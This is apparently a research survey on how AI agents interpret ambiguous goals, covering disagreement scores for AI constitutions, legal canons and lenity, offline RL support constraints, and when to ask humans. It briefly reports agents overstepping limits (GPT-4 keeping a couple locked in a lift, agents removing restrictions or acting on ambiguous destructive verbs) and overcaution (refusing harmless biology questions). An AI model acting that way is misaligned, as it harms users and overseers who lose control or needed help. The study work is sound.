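Language models usually receive their goals as prose: a user's instruction, a business's house rules, and sometimes a developer's long published specification or "constitution" of principles. The candidate interpretations are then different readings of the same text. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby, unaware that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown. GPT-4 acknowledged that imprisoning them could also count as harm, but it shut the doors and was still refusing to open them 16 hours into the story.

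GPT-4 gave both readings, but models often apply one without giving any others. To find rival readings, researchers therefore write or generate cases the text might cover and compare how several models or people apply it to each one. They treat disagreement as a sign that the text doesn't settle the case.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this test into a score. They ask each reader whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case, because the answer to both may be no. For example, a ban on using AI for homework doesn't clearly cover a student who has an AI quiz her on the course. Let $x_k$ be reader $k$'s verdict, which is 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 for undecided. With $\ell$ readers, an average verdict of $\bar x$ and a variance between readers of $s^2$, the disagreement is

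$$4\bar x(1-\bar x) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_k x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2.$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when half the readers choose 1 and half choose 0, and all of it comes from the last term. The score is also 1 when every reader is undecided, but then all of it comes from the first term. An agent that checked only whether its readers gave the same answer would miss the ambiguity in the second case. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) makes a related distinction for technical standards between a gap, where the text specifies nothing, and a fork, where it allows incompatible behaviours.

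Dong and colleagues' disagreement score distinguished policies that sounded decisive but split readers from policies that sounded indecisive but did not split them. Asking a model to rate ambiguity directly is simpler, but those ratings failed to separate the two kinds. Their cheaper version of the score uses a language model to simulate the readers. Its results correlated with real people's disagreement in the one area they checked, university policies on speech.

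### Stress-testing a published specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had three language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. They also added versions in which the user clearly favours one side, for a total of more than 410,000 requests.

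Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model call placed each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For a request $x$ and a group of models $M$, the disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big),$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high. If eleven models give the same score, the twelfth reaches that threshold only by being six points away, so the filter mostly finds broad splits. A unanimity rule would stop for a much milder dissenter.

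To relate the disagreements to a specific text, the researchers studied five models that OpenAI had trained to follow its published specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) read the whole specification and decided by majority vote whether each response complied. A response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table compares 1,000 random requests with 1,000 on which the five models disagreed strongly.

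| | Random requests | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When five quite different responses all fail, the text may be impossible to satisfy. In some of these cases, helping the user broke a safety restriction and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. Within the high-disagreement set, all five responses failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

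But most of the high-disagreement requests are in the middle row, where the specification may have been clear and some models didn't follow it. Models can also behave differently without any dispute over what the text permits. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing, but all the responses passed.

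The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence about the text, because all three read the same document. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a principle that allows pushback against requests that go against the user's interests, while Claude objected, citing an exception that lets users have their own material transformed.

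For 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement, each of the five responses drew an objection from at least one judge. An agent that needed every judge's approval could not have given any of them.

### Separating the text from its readers

Disagreement among all twelve models is weaker evidence of ambiguity, because their developers trained them on different documents and data. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to stress ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Some differences were unrelated to how the models interpreted the text. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus.

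He and colleagues reduced this problem by showing every reader the rule in question. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and used five openly available models to judge whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments differed in more than half the conversations. They differed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

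That seems to make it the most ambiguous rule of the 56. But when He and colleagues had a single model apply each rule under 12 reading instructions, its verdicts on the equality rule varied the least. This may be because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. One model might fail every recipe that doesn't mention equal rights, whichever instruction it gets, while another passes them all. If so, the models on the panel disagreed about how to treat an irrelevant rule, and testing a single model under 12 instructions could not reveal that disagreement.

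A model may also disagree because it lacks the ability to apply a definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested definitions of harmful content at the technology company Cisco. When they replaced a paragraph-long definition with a detailed one (the document on harassment has over 300 lines), disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. Since the models were the same, their different habits had mattered mainly because the short definitions left room for them. But GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, still disagreed with the reference model about ten times as often as the full GPT-5.4 did. It probably couldn't apply the long document, and builders should drop such a model from the panel.

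People also disagree when applying written definitions. For the non-violent crime category, three human annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three leading models given the same document disagreed on 84. Some annotators put a conversation in a neighbouring category without applying the definition they were given. Agreement between models is not fully reliable either, since models from one family share biases.

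### Constraining how models read

Courts have long used standard principles, called canons of construction, to limit how judges read statutes. He et al. turned 12 such approaches into instructions for models. Under "Narrow", the model follows the ordinary meaning of the words, as textualist judges do, and under "Broad", it follows the purpose of the rule. Under "Negative Implication", it treats anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded. Under "Harmonization", it looks for a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible.

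They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the panel had disagreed on most. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one disagrees and about 0.97 when the split is three to two.

| Rule | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
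| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions helped, but none was best for every rule. "Negative Implication" worked best for the rule about equality and worst for the rule about assumptions about the user. Instructions can also create disagreement where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all 12 instructions lowered average disagreement, but in conversations where the models had been unanimous, 11 of them added more disagreement per conversation than they removed per conversation elsewhere.

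Even when an instruction to read a rule narrowly or broadly works, it is little evidence of what the rule's author meant. The two readings sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same response, so builders who impose one are choosing the verdict themselves. If an agent may act only where the candidate interpretations agree, imposing a reading removes some candidates and so enlarges the region where the agent may act. That is reasonable if the builders know how they want the text read, but otherwise the agent gains permission to act without any new evidence about its goal.

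### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. Legislatures amend statutes that cause trouble in court, and government agencies turn vague ones into detailed regulations. He and colleagues automated this with a small model that proposed new wordings and a larger one that judged them under the 12 reading instructions. One version repeatedly chose the wording with the least disagreement. Another trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and for staying close to the original wording.

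On five rules, the best rewrites cut average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to below 0.10. For a rule about long-term risks to humanity, it fell to 0.016. If one of the 12 readings differs from the rest, the entropy is about 0.41, so with an average of 0.016, at least one reading could still differ in up to 4% of the conversations. The framework's stated aim is to minimise disagreement in the worst scenario, but the experiments minimised the average, which can be low despite rare conflicts.

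Rewriting a rule to make it clearer can also change its meaning. The method that only chose the wording with the least disagreement turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. He and colleagues asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning. Rewrites from the reinforcement-learning version usually passed this check, while those from the selection-only method usually failed. Some changes are easy to overlook. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the selected rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. A response that never mentions either, such as a soup recipe, satisfies the rewrite but arguably not the original.

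In Berlin and Swanda's process, an AI system traces each disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. This amounts to asking the goal-giver about disputed cases in advance and writing down the answers.

Neither remedy keeps a rule suited to a changing world. Dong and colleagues point out that some ambiguity helps laws adapt to new technology. Precise wording can also go out of date, as the stopped-heart definition of death did.

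### The rule of lenity

Some ambiguity remains after both remedies. When two readings of a criminal statute are equally plausible, courts in the United States apply the *rule of lenity* and choose the one that favors the defendant (Sidhu, 2025, *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*). In *United States v. Santos* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether the "proceeds" of a crime meant all the money taken in or only the profit. Four of the nine justices relied on lenity to choose profit.

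Suppose an illegal business takes in $100,000 and has costs of $90,000. Spending the $10,000 profit counts as using proceeds under either reading, while spending the other $90,000 counts under only one. Lenity therefore works like the unanimity rule, with "don't punish" as the default action. None of the 12 instructions that He and colleagues tested resembles lenity, because they are meant to reduce disagreement, whereas lenity determines who bears the consequences of any disagreement that remains.

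Harawa's *Reviving lenity* traces the rule of lenity to fair notice and the separation of powers. In 1820, the Supreme Court refused to apply a statute about killings on the "high seas" to a killing on a river in China, though Chief Justice John Marshall acknowledged that the argument for applying it had force. The Court reasoned that Congress had to say so if it wanted to punish killings on rivers.

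Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Builders who apply this rule to an agent would need to be careful not to treat the agent as the defendant, because it would then be free to do anything its prohibitions didn't clearly forbid. Under the agreement proposal, the agent is in the position of the government, which needs clear authority before it acts.

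Judges also disagree about how much ambiguity should trigger the rule of lenity. Some decisions require only a reasonable doubt that remains after using the ordinary tools of interpretation. Others require "grievous ambiguity", a phrase that comes from a 1974 case and that the Supreme Court has never clearly defined. According to Harawa, every federal appeals court has used both standards. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that lenity should apply last and rarely affect the outcome. Similarly, an agent with enough instructions for interpreting its goal could resolve every doubt before its default applied.

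### Whether agents notice ambiguous instructions

All these tests require someone to suspect that a text is ambiguous and assemble a panel. An agent has to notice the ambiguity by itself, before it acts. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes agents that ask a question, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption lets the user correct a report afterwards, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

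Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents still don't reliably notice when instructions are underspecified. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from the instructions for long tasks, concludes that agents lack robust ways to recognise what is missing. Some agents cut corners or removed restrictions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), five coding agents received underspecified instructions for managing computer systems. One acted rather than asking, deferring or refusing in 83% of runs, and the others did so in roughly half. Most acted less often as the instructions became vaguer, but the potential damage from a mistake made almost no difference. Four of the five agents used small models, so stronger models may do better.

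Counting harmful actions can make agents look more careful than they are. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines five cases where an instruction used a verb with several practical meanings, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. In one case, GPT-4o remarked that some articles "can be cleared" and then did nothing, so it avoided harm only by luck. In two others, models took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and acted on it. A Claude Opus model made the opposite mistake on a fully specified task, stopping to ask for a customer's account number it didn't need.

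## Keeping a policy inside the region: support constraints from offline reinforcement learning

An agent that can detect when its candidate interpretations of a goal disagree still needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that keeps it where they agree. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning study the similar problem of keeping a policy close to the data it was trained on.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out during training. This suits places like hospitals, where experiments are risky. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The agent typically learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward from taking $a$ in $s$. Standard Q-learning repeatedly moves this estimate towards

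$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every action, including those that never appear in the data. Suppose ten such actions are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, and the update copies that error into earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1.5 at every step can add up to about 150. An agent that learns by acting would try the overrated action and discover the error, but an offline agent can't try actions while it learns.

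Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much damage this does. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot, but only the first agent's actions produced the data. The second agent did far worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on an expert's data, it soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and chose others whose value it overestimated.

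More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on expert data for a simulated running robot. The agent predicted huge rewards but earned negative ones, no matter how many samples they added. Ordinary Q-learning often did well on random-policy data, which included every kind of action.

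### Restricting the actions

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s',a').$$

A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so Fujimoto and colleagues' practical method, BCQ, trains a generative model $G$ to imitate the actions in the data. In each state, BCQ draws $n$ actions from the model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest estimated value:

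$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi_i} Q(s, a_i + \xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(s), \quad |\xi_i| \le \Phi.$$

With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the agent just imitates the data. As both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The constraint is therefore soft. An action that the model produces once in a thousand draws has a 1% chance of appearing when $n = 10$ and a 63% chance when $n = 1000$.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, only BCQ matched or beat the data-generating policy on every task. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 re-test, found that existing offline methods failed to beat the single policy that had generated the data.

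Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ stayed too close to the frequencies in the data. Suppose past operators turned left 90% of the time and right 10%, and that turning left is worth 1 and turning right 10. An agent that copies these frequencies earns 1.9 on average. One that may use any action in the data's *support*, the actions that occur with non-negligible probability, can always turn right and earn 10. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the data's policy chose $a$ in $s$, the permitted policies are

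$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \text{ whenever } \beta(a \mid s) < \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the agent can always turn right, but with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it has to turn left. A higher threshold protects the agent from bad estimates but may exclude the best policy.

Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates this rule by comparing a few actions from the policy with a few from the data. Such small samples show roughly which actions occur but little about how often. On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ by large margins. When Kumar and colleagues used a measure that compares frequencies instead, results on such data got worse.

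### Pessimism about what the data leave open

Other methods let the agent consider any action but assume the worst about the ones it can't evaluate. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four models to predict the next state and measured their largest disagreement,

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|.$$

Where this exceeds a threshold, the planner assumes the action leads to a made-up state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a penalty of $\kappa$ at every step. The agent then plans in this altered world. Kidambi and colleagues prove that any policy's value there is approximately a lower bound on its real value. MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 datasets, and the next-best method had the best score on five.

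The bound is only approximate, and small model errors can shift it substantially. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from −100 to 100. If the models' predicted probabilities are off by 0.001 in the region treated as known, the bound can shift by about 20.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a version space, as in selective classification, but one made of value functions. A function $f$ stays in the version space $F_\pi$ for a policy $\pi$ if $f(s,a)$ is close to $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ across the data. The agent then chooses

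$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{f \in F_\pi} f(s_0, \pi),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. A single function has to account for the whole plan, so this rule avoids the excessive caution of taking a separate minimum at each step, as in the earlier example of lava and ice. Given enough data and a suitable class of functions, the result is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover, including the one that produced them.

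Searching all policies this way is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical algorithm. Halving its guaranteed error takes about 32 times as much data, compared with about four times for the ideal rule. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses the approach as the basis of a method that learns offline from people's preferences.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), agents had saturated D4RL, the standard set of tasks, by 2024, and researchers now mostly use a harder set called OGBench. *Q-Flow* (2026) improved on an earlier method on OGBench by 10.6 percentage points on average but still struggled with some manipulation puzzles. Agents trained only on a fixed dataset still fall well short of the performance they could achieve. In *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026), the new method's average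 success rate was 53% after offline training and 91% after the agent also practised in the environment. In one group of tasks, it rose from 7% to 75%.

Support constraints are also used for robots that train in simulators. A simulator may leave out a real barrier, and a robot trained without limits will learn to move through it. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, start with a policy that learned from real demonstrations and turns random noise into actions. They freeze it and train a second policy in simulation to choose the noise, so the robot mostly selects among actions the first policy could already produce, though it may also make small corrections. Across eight tasks with a real robot hand, average success rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative.

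Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question pessimism in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, using the example of an agent with two slot machines. The data show that the first machine pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays the first machine forever. Their agent, NEUBAY, maximises its average reward over many plausible world models, so it tries the second machine briefly and switches if that machine pays better.

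NEUBAY scored 80.1 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets but only 3 of 15 datasets with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. On one of those, adding a small penalty for uncertainty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

The slot-machine argument doesn't apply to ambiguous goals. NEUBAY can learn from trying the second machine because its payout is a reward NEUBAY can measure. If an agent is uncertain whether its goal is the coin or the wall, touching the wall won't resolve that uncertainty. The agent can learn how the world works by acting, but it needs other evidence about what its builders meant.

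### Support as an inner estimate of agreement

Suppose the builders have labelled every state and action in a dataset $D$ with a reward, and an interpretation counts as a candidate only if it reproduces those labels. All candidates $R_i$ then agree on the rewards in the data:

$$D \subseteq \{(s,a) : R_i(s,a) = R_j(s,a) \text{ for all } i,j\}.$$

The support of the reward-labeled data therefore gives an inner estimate of the agreement region, and the agent can use it without listing candidate interpretations of the goal. Records without reward labels don't count toward this support because they only provide information about how the world behaves.

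The region where the goal interpretations agree may be much larger than the support of the training data. CoinRun levels with new obstacles and the coin at the right-hand end lie outside the training data, but "coin" and "right" still agree on them. An agent confined to the support would not act in these levels. Xie and colleagues' theorem allows for this by splitting the agent's possible loss into a part from inside the support and a part from outside, which vanishes if the value functions that fit the data agree there. The region that MOReL treats as known is also larger than its data, because its four models can make the same prediction about a state that none of them was trained on.

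However, agreement is weaker evidence outside the support, where the labels no longer force the candidates to agree and they may do so only because the list is missing a rival. Ensembles of learned reward models have the same problem. MOReL's test also doesn't detect disagreement about goals, because Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward is known. Their models can agree perfectly about what will happen while the candidate goals disagree about whether it is good.

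Pessimistic methods already protect an agent against many rival rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, as a step towards explaining why agents trained on wrong rewards can still perform well. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these datasets often did better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

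Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pessimistic agent tries above all to stay within the data, which often contain mostly sensible behaviour. In one grid world, recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, so the only way to stay within the data for long was to reach the goal. The builders' choice of what to record therefore influenced what the agent pursued. This helps if they recorded good behaviour, but Li and colleagues warn that biased data can also make an agent behave wrongly even when its reward is right.

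#### Noise and finite data

If the labels are noisy, candidates only have to match them approximately, so they agree only approximately on the support. Suppose each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. After four visits to the same state and action, a 95% confidence interval for the true reward is about 2 wide, so two candidates inside it could differ by that much. To keep them within 0.5 of each other, the agent needs 62 visits. The usable support therefore includes only the state-action pairs that appear often in the data, which may be a small fraction of all the pairs that appear.

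A good average fit can also hide large disagreements. A candidate with an average squared error of 0.01 could match 9,999 of 10,000 records exactly and be wrong by 10 on the other. Builders who select candidates by average error should also check the largest errors, especially on rare records.

With continuous states and actions, the agent can't rely on finding an exact match in the data, so it has to judge what is close enough. A generative model may assign high probability to an action with no example nearby. Candidate goals that match every recorded reward can still differ between the recorded points, so the inner estimate of the region depends on how quickly the builders think a goal's reward can change from one point to the next.

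### A trap inside the region

Even perfect labels don't solve the next problem. The candidates can agree about an action's immediate reward and disagree about where it leads. Consider a robot in a chain of five states, with two candidate goals and these invented rewards:

| State | Action | Next state | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | forward | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | back | 1 | 0 | 0 |
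| 2 | forward | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | forward | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | wait | 4 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | forward | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | wait | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The data contain the first five rows, and the two goals agree on all of them. A robot that checks only its next action will go forward from state 3, collect 10 points, and arrive in state 4, where every action, including waiting, lies outside the region. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted rewards from state 4 onward total 50 under the first goal and −50 under the second. The step out of state 3 earns the same immediate reward under both goals, but its long-run value is 55 under the first and −35 under the second.

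Some datasets have this gap. Fujimoto and colleagues show that an agent in a deterministic world can stay within its data if every next state in the records also appears as a starting state, unless the task ends there. Recording complete runs satisfies this condition. But if a supervisor steps in and stops the recording whenever the robot reaches state 4, the data will include actions that lead to state 4 but none taken from it.

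The robot could compare long-run values instead of immediate rewards, but it has to evaluate the same plan under both goals. Suppose state 4 had two exits, one worth 50 under the first goal and −50 under the second, and the other the reverse. If the robot calculates the value of state 4 under each goal by assuming it takes the best exit for that goal, it gets 50 both times. The goals appear to agree that it should go there, but either exit is worth −50 under one of them.

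### Keeping only states from which the agent can stay

The remedy is to remove every action that can lead to a dead end, and to repeat this until nothing more needs removing. Let $K_0$ be the agreement region, as a set of state-action pairs, and let $N(s,a)$ be the states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$K_{k+1} = \{(s,a) \in K_k : \text{every } s' \in N(s,a) \text{ has some } a' \text{ with } (s',a') \in K_k\}.$$

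In the chain, the first round removes "forward" from state 3, because state 4 has no permitted action. That leaves state 3 with none, so the second round removes "forward" from state 2. The third round removes nothing. The robot can still wait in state 1 or move back and forth between states 1 and 2, which earns about 5.3 points over its lifetime.

The result is the largest part of the region in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can stay inside a set of pairs, each pair has a continuation in the set, so no round removes it.

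Looking a fixed number of steps ahead isn't enough. From state 2, a robot that checks one step ahead sees that state 3 has a permitted action and moves there, and by then it is too late. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any fixed planning horizon, even if the agent knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly. The paper's alternative is to score each action by the familiarity of the least familiar situation the agent will have to pass through afterwards if it chooses as well as possible.

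The same recursion works for disagreement. If $\delta(s,a)$ is the largest gap between the candidates' immediate rewards, and each action has one possible result $s'$, then

$$W(s,a) = \max\Big\{\delta(s,a),\; \min_{a'} W(s',a')\Big\}$$

is the worst gap the agent can't avoid once it takes the action. In the chain, $W$ is 0 for going back from state 2 and 10 for going forward. The agent keeps the actions for which $W$ is within the tolerance $\tau$.

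Small differences can add up over many steps. If the candidates differ by at most $\tau$ at each step, their values for the same policy can differ by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a difference in value of 10.

The threshold also determines how useful the agent is. When Kang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated hopping robot, the robot fell over under a loose constraint, hopped to its target under a moderate one, and stood still under a strict one.

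#### A penalty instead of a ban

MOReL's halt state discourages traps without forbidding them, so its effect depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot treats every action in state 4 as a halt. It collects $1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10$ points by walking there, compared with 5.3 for staying in the first two states. The halt penalty must be at least 6.5 points, measured from state 4, to keep the robot away. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a current method that is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style world, except that the halt state gives zero reward. A robot using this method in the chain would walk into the trap.

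A penalty does have one advantage over a strict ban. If the robot starts in state 3, no plan is permitted, so a ban leaves it with no basis for choosing an action. A penalty, or the score $W$, still lets it choose the least bad way out. Builders who prefer a ban must ensure that the agent starts where it can stay inside the region and can reach the default action.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

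The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows what its actions do. If several models of the dynamics fit the data, $N(s,a)$ has to include every next state that is possible under any of them. This can shrink the safe set drastically. Suppose one model predicts that the robot sometimes slips into state 3 when it backs out of state 2. The procedure then removes "back", which leaves state 2 without a permitted action, so it also removes "forward" from state 1, and the robot can only wait.

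More data can make a slip look unlikely but can't rule it out. If the robot has backed out of state 2 a hundred times without slipping, the true chance of a slip could still be about 3%. At that rate, it would almost certainly slip at least once in the next hundred attempts. An agent that refuses every action that could conceivably lead to a trap may never move, so in practice builders have to accept some chance that the agent will leave the region over a given period.

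*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) makes caution adjustable. At each step, the method samples $N$ models of the dynamics and uses the $k$-th lowest of their predicted values. With ten models and $k = 1$, one model that predicts a slip is enough to make the robot avoid an action. With $k = 3$, the method disregards the two lowest values.

The models must also vary enough that at least one predicts the slip. When Ni and colleagues reduced NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 models to five, its average score on D4RL's locomotion tasks fell from 80.1 to 65.9.

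Errors in a learned safety score add to the problem. Kang and colleagues' guarantee weakens over time when the score discounts the future, as it does in their practical algorithm. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other errors, if an action's score indicates a data density of at least 0.1, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.002.

Some newer systems try to avoid situations where their own predictions are uncertain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a filter that can override a robot's chosen action. The filter includes the world model's uncertainty in the robot's state and uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for too much uncertainty. It then identifies actions that would lead to known failures or to situations where the model is unreliable, much as the procedure above works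 back from state 4.

The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious it is while the robot is running. It compares each predicted state with what the robot then observes, uses adaptive conformal inference to build a set of plausible errors, and scores an action by the lowest safety value in that set. This makes the robot more careful after bad predictions, but the extra caution comes too late if the first bad prediction leads the robot into state 3.

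## Asking a human where interpretations disagree

If a person tells an agent which interpretation of its goal is right, the agent can drop the others, and the agreement region grows. But people's time is limited, so the agent has to decide when a question is worth asking and which question to ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an action is worth 10 under one interpretation of the goal and −50 under another, and the agent gives the interpretations probabilities of 70% and 30%. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, it averages $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 50 = -8$, so abstaining is better. If it asks first and acts only when the answer is favourable, it averages $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$, minus any value lost by asking. It should ask if that loss is less than 7.

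In general, if the favourable interpretation has probability $p$, the possible gain is $g$ and the possible loss is $\ell$, a correct answer is worth

$$p g - \max\{0,\; p g - (1-p)\ell\}.$$

The maximum is the most the agent can expect without asking. With the stakes above, the answer is worth most, about 8.3, when $p$ is 5/6, where the agent would do equally well by acting or abstaining. When $p$ is 95%, it is worth only 2.5, because acting without asking already averages 7.

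That last figure is for an agent that maximises its average. Under the unanimity rule, the agent can't act while the unfavourable interpretation is still a candidate, so it must either ask or abstain, and the same answer is worth 9.5. The agent can check whether the rule allows an action without using probabilities, but it needs them to decide how much to give up for an answer.

An answer can also apply to more than one decision. If the 70–30 choice will come up 100 times, the answer is worth 700, and the agent should ask even if asking lowers the total by 50.

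### Choosing the question

With many candidates, the agent also has to choose what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who wants an agent to buy her cheap flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. When the agent picks a $6 flight with a stopover, she adds a penalty for stops, and the agent switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never thinks to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys one.

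Inverse reward design would leave the agent unsure how much Alice minds flying overnight, because her reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best of those on offer. In the active version, the agent asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would make the agent buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but her preference for the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

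The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain. If $Q$ is the set of rewards on offer, $w$ the one Alice picks and $r$ her true reward, the gain is

$$H[w \mid Q] - \mathbb{E}_r\, H[w \mid Q, r],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates. A question on which two of them predict one answer and two predict the other gains 1 bit, and a question that separates one candidate from the other three gains 0.81. If Alice would answer by tossing a coin whatever she wanted, her answer would be just as hard to predict, but the second term would cancel the first and the gain would be zero.

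Information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. A question that splits the candidates evenly gains a full bit, but the answer is worth nothing to the agent if the same action is best under both halves. If an action is worth 10 with a probability of 95% and −1,000 otherwise, asking which case applies gains only 0.29 bits but is worth 9.5. Following Armstrong's advice to separate candidates that are hard to satisfy together comes closer to choosing questions by the value of their answers.

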